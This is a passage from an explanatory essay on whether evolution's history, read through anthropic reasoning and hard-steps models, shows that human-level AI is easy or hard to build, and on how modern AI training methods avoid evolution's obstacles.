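Under SSA, only the share of observers who find that their species evolved matters. That share is the same in both universes, so your own evolution doesn't change the odds between them. Under SIA, the number of such observers matters too. The easy universe has 10,000 times as many civilisations, so your odds in favour of it should rise by a factor of 10,000.

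The conclusion under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class included every animal with a brain, then in the hard universe only a tiny share of it would belong to civilisations, and SSA would favour the easy universe too. Shulman avoids this by treating Earth as a random pick from all planets with civilisations, but there is no agreed way to choose a reference class.

One of Shulman's examples makes SIA look sensible. A radio show flips a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is about 100 times as likely as heads. Under SIA, being born is rather like getting the call. People who reject SIA can say that the two cases differ in a way that matters, because you were already in the directory before the phone rang, but you weren't waiting to exist before you were born.

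SIA can also override almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easier to evolve than one success per 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, even if the biological evidence favours that rate by a trillion trillion to one.

Even under SIA, the easiest possible evolution is not the most likely. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be many civilisations, but few would be on planets as old as ours. Earth was about 4.5 billion years old when humans appeared, so SIA seems to favour evolution that typically takes a few billion years and succeeds fairly often.

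SIA favours explaining the lack of visible aliens by an obstacle that comes *after* intelligence evolves and stops civilisations from spreading through space. This makes the evolutionary argument for AI look strong, but only to people who already accept SIA, so everyone else needs evidence from biology.

### Why octopuses are better evidence than we are

Our ancestors had to evolve whatever human intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here to study them, but our existence didn't require the ancestors of octopuses to become clever. The physicist Don Page argued similarly in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) that only steps off our own ancestral line can give grounds for thinking a development is probable once the earlier steps have happened.

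Suppose the unlikely step in the hard universe is getting from a worm's nerves to a clever animal. Perhaps only 1 percent of its civilisations share their planet with clever animals that evolved separately, compared with 90 percent in the easy universe. Under SSA, finding octopuses and crows then makes the easy universe 90 times as likely as the hard one. But if the unlikely step is getting from a clever animal to a civilisation, clever animals will be common in both universes, and finding them doesn't help us tell which one we live in.

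Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that the evidence counts against evolution having needed extraordinary luck between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's. Memory, learning and tool use evolved several times from the tiny wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses. Crows even show some invention. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

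All these animals could have benefited from the same lucky event in a common ancestor. Nervous systems like theirs may have evolved only once, and early neurons might contain some design trick that is very hard to find. Their wormlike ancestor could also have had an obscure genetic mechanism that made larger brains possible much later, just as inherited light-sensitive proteins helped many lineages evolve eyes.

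Some kinds of shared luck matter less to engineers than others. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs gave the ancestors of both crows and elephants the chance to evolve intelligence, that makes intelligent life rarer, but engineers don't have to reproduce the event to build AI. Luck in the origin of neurons matters more. If neurons were very unlikely to evolve, and computer models of them leave out something important, engineers might have to discover the missing part themselves.

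A crow's way of thinking may also be impossible to extend into a human's. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are little help in designing a program that can do anything else. If octopus and crow brains are like that, they are poor evidence that human-level minds evolve easily. In his talk, Shulman gives three possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, there is a hard step between clever animals and us, or the wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that could be extended unusually far.

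### How many lucky steps could there be since the first brains?

In the hard-steps model, very unlikely steps tend to be spread evenly over the time a planet stays habitable. If there were too many of them, intelligence would usually evolve with less habitable time remaining than Earth has. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21 percent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did.

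The same model limits how many of the steps could have happened since nervous systems evolved. Suppose there were five in total and the last produced human intelligence. The other four could then have fallen anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses make up about 12 percent of that time, so the chance that none of the four falls within it is

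(1 − 0.124)⁴ ≈ 0.59

The chance that two or more of the other four hard steps came after the first nervous systems is about 8 percent, so there were probably only one or two hard steps in that time, counting the last one. The chance that any of the other four came in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that the human line has had at most one hard step since the split.

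In the online discussion *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a reader asked why this should make anyone more hopeful about AI. One of the paper's two authors replied that the timing makes it hard to believe that a human brain required hundreds of separate, very unlikely inventions, as someone might otherwise have thought. Engineers are more likely to succeed if they have fewer such inventions to reproduce.

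This is a good reply about the number of steps, but the dates can't show how hard each step is. A single astronomically unlikely step could be harder for engineers to reproduce than a hundred ordinary ones.

The model can also fail to detect a dead end. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and that animals with it fill every niche where a better design might have started. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the few planets that got a good design first, the dates would look much like Earth's. Another reader objected that mass extinctions can undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could make the model undercount hard steps, though they think the error is small at plausible rates of extinction.

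They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". They find strong support for premise 2 under SIA, and a mixed picture with "perhaps moderate support" under SSA. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats this conclusion and describes the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased. "Unbiased" is slightly too strong, because luck in the common ancestor could still bias the evidence. The evidence also covers evolution only up to the intelligence of a crow or an elephant, while the hard-paths hypothesis is mostly about the steps after that.

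### Could one lucky part have made the difference?

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy described how a single lucky event could fit all this evidence. She supposed that human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve step by step, with a "hard" module, which is too complex for any search to find in a reasonable time.

On this account, our ancestors first had an early version of the easy module, which worked with a crude substitute for the hard one, something like a rule of thumb that works in a narrow range of situations. Then the real hard module appeared by chance in an ancestor that resembled a chimpanzee. Selection quickly reshaped the easy module to use it, and modern humans were the result. The last stretch of human evolution would have been fast even though it began with an astronomically unlikely event. Crows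 and octopuses would have only the crude substitute, so finding more animals like them would be little evidence of how hard it is to reach our level.

Kosoy suspects that such a module exists because of her conjecture, based on the theory of computation, that the work needed to find the most intelligent program of a given length grows exponentially with the length. If so, evolution should have failed to find the module on almost every planet, and ours would be a rare exception. Engineers couldn't design the hard module from scratch either, so they would have to copy it from the human brain and could then improve only the easy part.

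She also looked for evidence against her idea in the dates. If some other requirement for human intelligence had evolved shortly before the lucky event, the event would have followed suspiciously soon. The best candidate she found was hands, which she dated to about 100 million years ago. Trees may last for another 600 million years, so an event equally likely at any time in those 700 million years would have about a 14 percent chance of happening in the first 100 million. The event therefore came a little early, but not early enough to rule out her idea.

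One reader thought that chimpanzees already have too many human traits, including self-awareness and an understanding of other minds, for the hard step to lie between them and humans. Others objected to the mathematics, because a problem can become exponentially harder as it grows and still be manageable at the size that matters. Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible for this reason.

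The biggest weakness of her idea is that nobody has identified the hard module. Complex organs normally evolve through many useful intermediate forms, and a large, finished module that appears all at once would be very unusual. Still, her idea shows that the existence of clever animals and a short list of hard steps isn't enough to prove that AI is easy to build. Even if the module exists, a machine trained on human writing learns from the products of brains that already have it, so the machine might acquire some of what the module does without anyone having to rediscover it.

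### How much computing did evolution do?

Some people tried to turn the evolutionary argument into a numerical estimate. If engineers could run evolution in software, they would need enough computing power but no new insight into intelligence. This version of the argument replaces premise 3 with the claim that fast enough computers will soon exist.

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal brain activity in a single year. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵) makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating these 10²⁵ neurons would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron had to be. However, their figures for the computation each neuron requires seem to give a lower end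 of about 10³⁴.

The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, which would only just reach the lower end of the published range.

Engineers simulating evolution could avoid much of this computation. Much of natural selection acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, whereas an engineer could reward intelligence directly with tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom said that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they had no good way to tell which. With so much uncertainty, the estimate can't show that simulated evolution is practical.

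In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in a forecast of when AI would have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her forecast combined six biological comparisons, which she called anchors. As Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain, the evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computing done by a typical animal and by the number of animals:

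10¹⁶ seconds × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10²¹ animals = 10⁴¹ FLOP

FLOP here means the total number of floating-point operations, or single calculations, rather than a speed. Shulman and Bostrom's computers would do between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ calculations in their year of running, so Cotra's figure is towards the low end of their range. She meant it as a soft upper limit on what engineers would need and gave it only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

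Ahuja and Schmidt collected later revisions of Cotra's estimate in a 2023 draft and added one of their own. Most of the disagreement is about the environment. Cotra counted only what happens inside brains, but animals evolve by interacting with an environment, and a simulation of evolution would need one too.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Neurons only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons plus a simple simulated environment | Still about 10⁴¹ |
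| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, used as efficiently as physics allows | 10⁴⁵ |
| The whole Earth, simulated molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |
| Neurons, with a correction for selection effects | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, used as efficiently as a human body uses energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The last row is the upper limit that Ahuja and Schmidt propose. It is less precise than it looks, since they describe the conversion of FLOP into intelligence as "abstract and weird". They also thought the exercise mattered less by 2023 than in 2021, because forecasters could now look at AI progress directly.

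Estimates that count only neurons or sunlight leave out the planets where evolution never produced human-level intelligence. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, rerunning it once will almost certainly fail. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) acknowledges the same limitation in its own estimate of computing time, which leaves open how much human-like intelligence depended on accidents.

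Ege Erdil tried to work out how much this matters in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Using a model of Hanson's in which civilisations spread through space, he put the chance that a planet produces one within ten billion years at around 10⁻²⁰. Repeating evolution on 10²⁰ simulated planets would be hopeless. But running one planet for longer could be much cheaper, because with *n* hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2ⁿ. To make success reasonably likely, the run has to be longer by a factor of about

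10^(20/n)

The factor is 10²⁰ with one hard step, 10,000 with five, and only 100 with ten, which is roughly the number of steps Hanson estimates. So selection effects may seem to hardly change the answer.

That is too optimistic for two reasons. The formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the others soon become likely as the run gets longer, and the factor is close to the 10²⁰ for a single step. Erdil also pointed out that in an infinite universe the true chance could be far below 10⁻²⁰, and we could not tell from anything we observe.

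However, the correction could also be much too large. An engineer who starts with simulated neurons doesn't have to wait for life to begin or for complex cells to evolve. If all the hard steps came before the first nervous system, no correction is needed for AI, however empty the galaxy is. The right correction depends on how much luck evolution needed after that point, which evidence from clever animals can help us estimate but evidence about humans can't.

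### What would earlier intelligent species change?

If human-level minds evolve easily, they might have evolved on Earth before. Suppose that on the "easy" hypothesis we should expect three earlier origins on average, and that palaeontologists would detect each one with probability *d*. If the origins are independent, the chance of finding none is

exp(−3d)

If the "hard" hypothesis is true, there were almost certainly no earlier origins, so the chance of finding none is close to 1. The last column starts from even odds between the two hypotheses.

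| Chance of detecting each origin (*d*) | Chance of finding none if "easy" is true | Confidence in "easy" after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 43% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

Not finding earlier intelligent species is strong evidence against this version of "easy" if they would be easy to detect, but weak evidence if they would usually leave no trace. Even if they would leave no trace at all, confidence in "easy" would only stay at its starting value of 50 percent. The possibility of lost species can therefore weaken an argument for hard paths, but it can't be an argument for easy ones.

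A single value of *d* is too simple, since a land mammal is much easier to detect than a soft-bodied sea animal. Suppose we expect two origins on land, with a 60 percent chance of detecting each, and one in the sea, with a 5 percent chance. We should then expect to detect 1.25 origins, and the chance of finding none is about 0.29. Since land accounts for 1.2 of those 1.25 expected detections, finding none is mostly evidence about origins on land.

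The figure of three is also an assumption. If clever animals have become common only recently, "easy" might instead predict an average of 0.3 earlier origins, and the chance of finding none would be about 76 percent even with excellent fossils. Finding no earlier intelligent species is therefore evidence against the idea that intelligence evolves easily at any time, but very weak evidence against the idea that it has recently become easy.

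Living animals provide another test. Humans may have driven out their closest rivals, but Shulman and Bostrom note that an intelligent species might not block others if it couldn't make technology. A human-level dolphin would presumably not stop a human-level octopus from evolving. If such species were common, whether we should expect to find one alive now would depend on how long they last. If three evolved at different times over 100 million years and each lasted one million, the chance of one being alive at a given moment would be only 3 percent. If each lasted 20 million years, the chance would be about 45 percent. So the lack of any living rival is evidence against long-lived human-level lineages, but not much evidence against brief ones.

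Discovering a second human-level species that evolved on Earth in a distant lineage would be far more informative than any of these calculations. Our existence doesn't require such a species, so the discovery would largely escape the selection effect, as octopuses do. It would also provide evidence about the stage from a clever animal to a human-level mind, which octopuses don't cover.

### Was it the mind or the technology that was hard?

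Suppose that one living planet in a million produces a technological civilisation. It could be that half of all living planets produce human-level minds and only one in 500,000 of those develops technology, or that one in 1,000 produces such minds and one in 1,000 of those develops technology. Both cases give the same number of civilisations but different prospects for AI.

In the first case, cognition was easy to evolve but technology was hard to develop. Premise 2 is then true of cognition, the part engineers want to copy, and rerunning evolution would take about two planets' worth of computing. The obstacles that kept other species from building anything would be irrelevant, because engineers already have hands, fire and factories. The objection from lost species depends on this case, which is also the more favorable one for AI.

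In the second case, the mind and technology were both hard to reach, but only the difficulty of the mind matters to engineers. Rerunning evolution might take 1,000 planets' worth of computing, or less if a longer run could replace some of the planets, so any estimate based on Earth alone would be too low.

Culture complicates the division, because the obstacles that keep rich culture rare may also keep human-level minds rare. An engineer might avoid those obstacles, because a machine can start with everything people have already written down. So the prospects for AI in the second case could be better than one would infer from the numbers.

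AI might not be extremely hard to build even if the mind itself was extremely hard to evolve. Premise 2 would then be false and the evolutionary argument would fail, but engineers can study a working brain and use methods that evolution never had. For example, physicists built a nuclear reactor, which no animal has ever evolved, four years after discovering fission.

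## Does training AI face the same obstacles as evolution?

Training an AI system avoids several obstacles that held evolution back, mainly because the system can learn from what people have already written. Since 2020, this has produced machines with broad abilities without anyone re-running evolution. The hard-paths hypothesis is therefore a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI than it was when Ngo proposed it. But AI's success is poor evidence about how hard the path was for animals, because these systems learn from writing that exists only because human minds had already evolved.

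### When would the environment hold AI back?

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo argued that computing power and better algorithms, the usual focus of AI forecasts, are not enough if the training tasks don't reward general intelligence. Neural networks are very good at learning exactly what they get feedback on, and large ones can memorise even random answers. Engineers can't train a system on every task they want it to handle, so broad ability has to be a by-product of training on the tasks they do use.

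A commenter objected that environments weren't limiting progress, since Go researchers had always had a perfect simulator and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without going through all its text even once. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms ten years ahead of their time and 10,000 times as much computing power. If not, the environment would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on it in the meantime.

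Another commenter thought that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture, and that a better learner could become generally intelligent from the same text. Ngo suspected that predicting text might not require reasoning, in which case a better learner would stop improving too. He thought it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced a system that could reason.

The 2021 model of AI-risk arguments considers seven routes to machines that can do almost all economically important mental work. For the two routes that the hypothesis affects, simulated evolution and deep learning, the rule is roughly

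arrival date = the later of (enough hardware, a suitable environment or dataset)

The model then takes the earliest date from any route. Suppose enough hardware will exist in 2035. If the hypothesis is false and suitable data exist by 2030, AI arrives in 2035, and faster chips would bring it sooner. If the hypothesis is true and nobody finds a suitable environment until 2050, faster chips make no difference on these two routes. Copying a human brain, another of the seven routes, might then come first, since it doesn't depend on finding such an environment.

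The model's estimate of computing power also depends on which meaning of "rare luck" applies. If Earth had an unusual environment, engineers have to find something like it, but the estimate stays the same. If Earth's environment was ordinary and evolution succeeded in it against the odds, the model multiplies the estimate to allow for all the failures.

### What can engineers do that evolution can't?

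| Engineers can | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward intelligence directly | Selection for brains only when they lead to more offspring | Systems can pass a test of intelligence by narrow means |
| Power a large artificial brain from outside | The need to find food for a large brain and survive a long childhood | Chips, electricity and training data are expensive |
| Save and copy partial successes | Extinction, and the loss of skills when experts die | Someone has to recognise which partial success is worth keeping |
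| Train on human writing | The need to invent language and build up a culture | Much of what people know is unwritten, and some things nobody knows yet |

Rewarding general intelligence directly helps less than one might expect, because tasks that seem to require it may not. AI researchers once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, so they would have considered chess a good way to reward it. Ngo advised anyone who thinks they have found tasks that require general intelligence to ask how their position differs from those researchers'.

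Saving partial successes lets engineers cross some of the valleys that stop evolution. In the valley that Boyd and Richerson describe, for example, an engineer could keep a system that copies others, even while copying is a disadvantage, until there is something worth copying. Engineers can also avoid some kinds of bad luck, such as Eth's example of a hostile climate. Earth may have been lucky to avoid becoming too hot or too frozen for complex life, but a simulated world need never have that problem.

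Human writing removes the largest obstacle. A machine that learns from text starts with billions of finished messages, so unlike our ancestors, it doesn't have to develop speaking and understanding together. Ngo accepted this point and edited his post to reflect it. He still thought some abilities might need data that people hadn't produced. For example, a system might have to train on thousands or millions of scientific theories before it learned to invent good ones, and scientists have not written that many.

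Culture also affects how much engineers have to discover. Human abilities grew quickly once skills began to accumulate, but the writer Sarah Constantin has pointed out that such a cultural feedback loop need not imply that our ancestors acquired one simple and powerful learning algorithm. The loop could have begun when a complicated collection of abilities, such as memory for sequences, imitation and vocal control, became just good enough together. Engineers would then have no single algorithm to find, but they might not need to build each ability separately if a machine can learn many of them from the writing that the loop produced.

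### Evolution and simulated worlds

Nobody has evolved a human-level mind in software, and the computing estimates suggest that a full re-run of evolution would be impractical. Researchers have instead used smaller simulated worlds. In 2021 DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents in XLand, a program that generates simple three-dimensional worlds and games. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then play games they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek, and sometimes used objects as ramps. But they didn't learn language or mathematics, which the games didn't require.

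Ngo expected it to be very hard to simulate a world in which agents can use tools as flexibly as people do. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, makes part of this easier. It generates a world from a written description, and a person or an AI agent can move around in it in real time. But at launch, the worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, agents could do only a limited range of things in them, and the system had trouble modelling several independent agents at once. These limits matter because Ngo lists both tools and companions among the influences on human ancestors.

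Evolution has worked better for improving computer programs. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. A language model suggests changes, the system runs and scores the new programs, and the model then suggests changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

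The mutations in AlphaEvolve are far from blind, because the language model that proposes them has learned from code that people wrote. Results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary search or used only a smaller language model. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that selection can find new things when it starts from human knowledge and candidates can be scored reliably, but it is not evidence that selection could produce a mind from scratch.

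### Learning from what people have written

Most large language models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Many researchers doubted that this could lead to general intelligence. Ngo recalls that DeepMind did little work on language when he worked there. He thinks this was because its leaders believed that intelligence needed data from a body acting in a world.

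But text prediction rewards partial understanding, as an easy path requires. Suppose the training text contains many sums of two three-digit numbers. Memorising all 810,000 such pairs would take a lot of space. A model that learns only to add the last digits will predict part of the answer better. Learning to carry improves the prediction again, and each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. The text also contains stories, arguments and computer programs, so a single training task rewards small improvements in many skills.

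Ngo made a similar argument in a 2021 document quoted in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, describing a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to understand them at a higher level and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he added that memorised rules of thumb can be enough for a narrow task, but not for tasks that are very varied, take a long time or come with few examples.

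This is a good reason to think that human text is an easy-path environment, or close to one. It doesn't show that such environments are common, because any text that rewards reasoning was written by people who could already reason.

### Rewards for tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and gets a reward when they work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had applied this to a pretrained model without giving it examples of worked-out reasoning. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent, and it learned to write longer solutions and check its own steps.

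Pretraining matters here because a reward can teach only a system that sometimes earns it. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, then in 16 attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

so training usually has something to reinforce. If a model with no pretraining had one chance in a billion, the figure would be about 0.000002 percent, and training would go nowhere. An untrained model is like a species with no gradual path, while a pretrained model starts partway up the slope.

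Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's existing abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But when Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer on a wider variety of tasks, it found solutions that the original seemed unable to reach in any number of attempts.

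Engineers can also have a model design its own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both write small programming puzzles and solve them, while ordinary software ran the code and checked the answers. If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the model's reward for writing it was

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

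The model received a reward of 0.875 for writing a puzzle that it solved in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 for one that it solved in seven out of eight. It received no reward for puzzles that it always or never solved. This scoring favored puzzles at the edge of the model's ability, and the puzzles became harder as the model improved. The average score on separate coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion adjustable parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

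This is the best answer so far to Ngo's worry about environments, because the training tasks get harder gradually without anyone having to design each step. But the models had already learned from human text and code, and the method works only where a computer can check the answer. In 2020, Ngo doubted that training on language alone would teach models to reason. Language models have since learned to reason, but companies added reinforcement learning on tasks that require reasoning, so he may have been partly right that something more than text prediction was needed.

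### How much have machines achieved?

METR, a research organisation, measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of these tasks involve software and have results that are easy to check, so the figures don't show that AI can replace a person for two working days in every job.

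Mathematics is a fairer test of Ngo's argument, since he doubted that most animals would ever evolve to do it at an advanced level. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Unlike chess programs, these systems came from models that can also translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

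Machines have reached broad competence, and have exceeded most people at some kinds of reasoning, by a much shorter route than evolution took. Believers in the hard-paths hypothesis can reply that this was possible only because humans had already produced an extremely unusual dataset. That seems correct, but the hypothesis then loses most of its importance for forecasting, because engineers already have the dataset.

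Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly rejects the argument that better training environments will push AI progress above its existing trend. That trend is already fast. When the post appeared, extending it implied that within three years AI systems would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. If the post is right, environments are one of several things that improve together, rather than the single bottleneck that Ngo feared.

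### What might human data leave out?

In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people will not be enough. They say AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, and that the data don't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't yet discovered. Silver and Sutton want systems to generate their own data by acting, so that the data improve as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

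Outside mathematics and programming, it is much harder to tell whether an action worked. *Echo* (2026), a paper about learning from users' corrections, describes this as the lack of an "automatic oracle". If an AI agent drafts a contract, a computer can confirm that the file exists, but not that the contract protects the client. Evolution didn't need such a check, because animals that made bad decisions left fewer offspring whether or not anyone judged them. Engineers have removed many of evolution's obstacles, but they have to supply their own measure of success.

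Silver was more optimistic about rewards in an earlier paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce learning, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute the hard-paths hypothesis, which is about whether a learner can reach those abilities in small steps.

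Sutton thinks AI researchers overestimate the importance of language. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he said that if we understood a squirrel's mind, we would be most of the way to understanding a human's. He thinks much of the difficulty lies in learning from experience, as all mammals do, and that large language models have skipped this part. He has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. On Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder called synthetic training data "a big mistake".

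The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agrees that language models are unlike animals, but doesn't think engineers should start again. In an October 2025 interview, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" because they train models to imitate humans rather than evolving them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how Karpathy and his interviewer compared pretraining with evolution. Evolution has to fit everything an animal inherits into about three gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on ways of learning more than knowledge. Pretraining also gives a model a great deal of knowledge. Ngo had suggested in 2020 that this small capacity may even have helped animals, by preventing evolution from storing a separate narrow skill for each situation.

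On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy judged from the dates when each evolved that complex cells were probably a harder step than animal intelligence. He was still surprised that evolution produced a species that accumulates knowledge, because he would have expected many animals that just did animal-like things.

He thought that language models lacked a comparable culture. They could read what people had written, but they weren't yet writing books for each other and building on them. He also complained that reinforcement learning wastes information. If a model takes several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, the reward strengthens the wrong turns along with the good ones. After training, a model also couldn't absorb a day's work into its long-term knowledge as a person does during sleep.

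These weaknesses matter less for a task if a system can compensate with more data. DeepSeek pretrained the model behind its 2025 results on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need about a million years to hear that many. An animal that learned this inefficiently would die, but a company can train a model this way wherever enough text exists. The inefficiency becomes a serious obstacle in a new job or a new science, where there is little to read and each mistake is expensive.

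*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models with writing, print and markets, which also give people access to what others know. On this view, a language model is better evidence of what human culture contains than of how easily a mind can arise. A clearer test of the hard-paths hypothesis would be whether a system could reach the same breadth in a simulated world, without any human writing or any model trained on it. No system has done this yet, and the agents in XLand fell far short.
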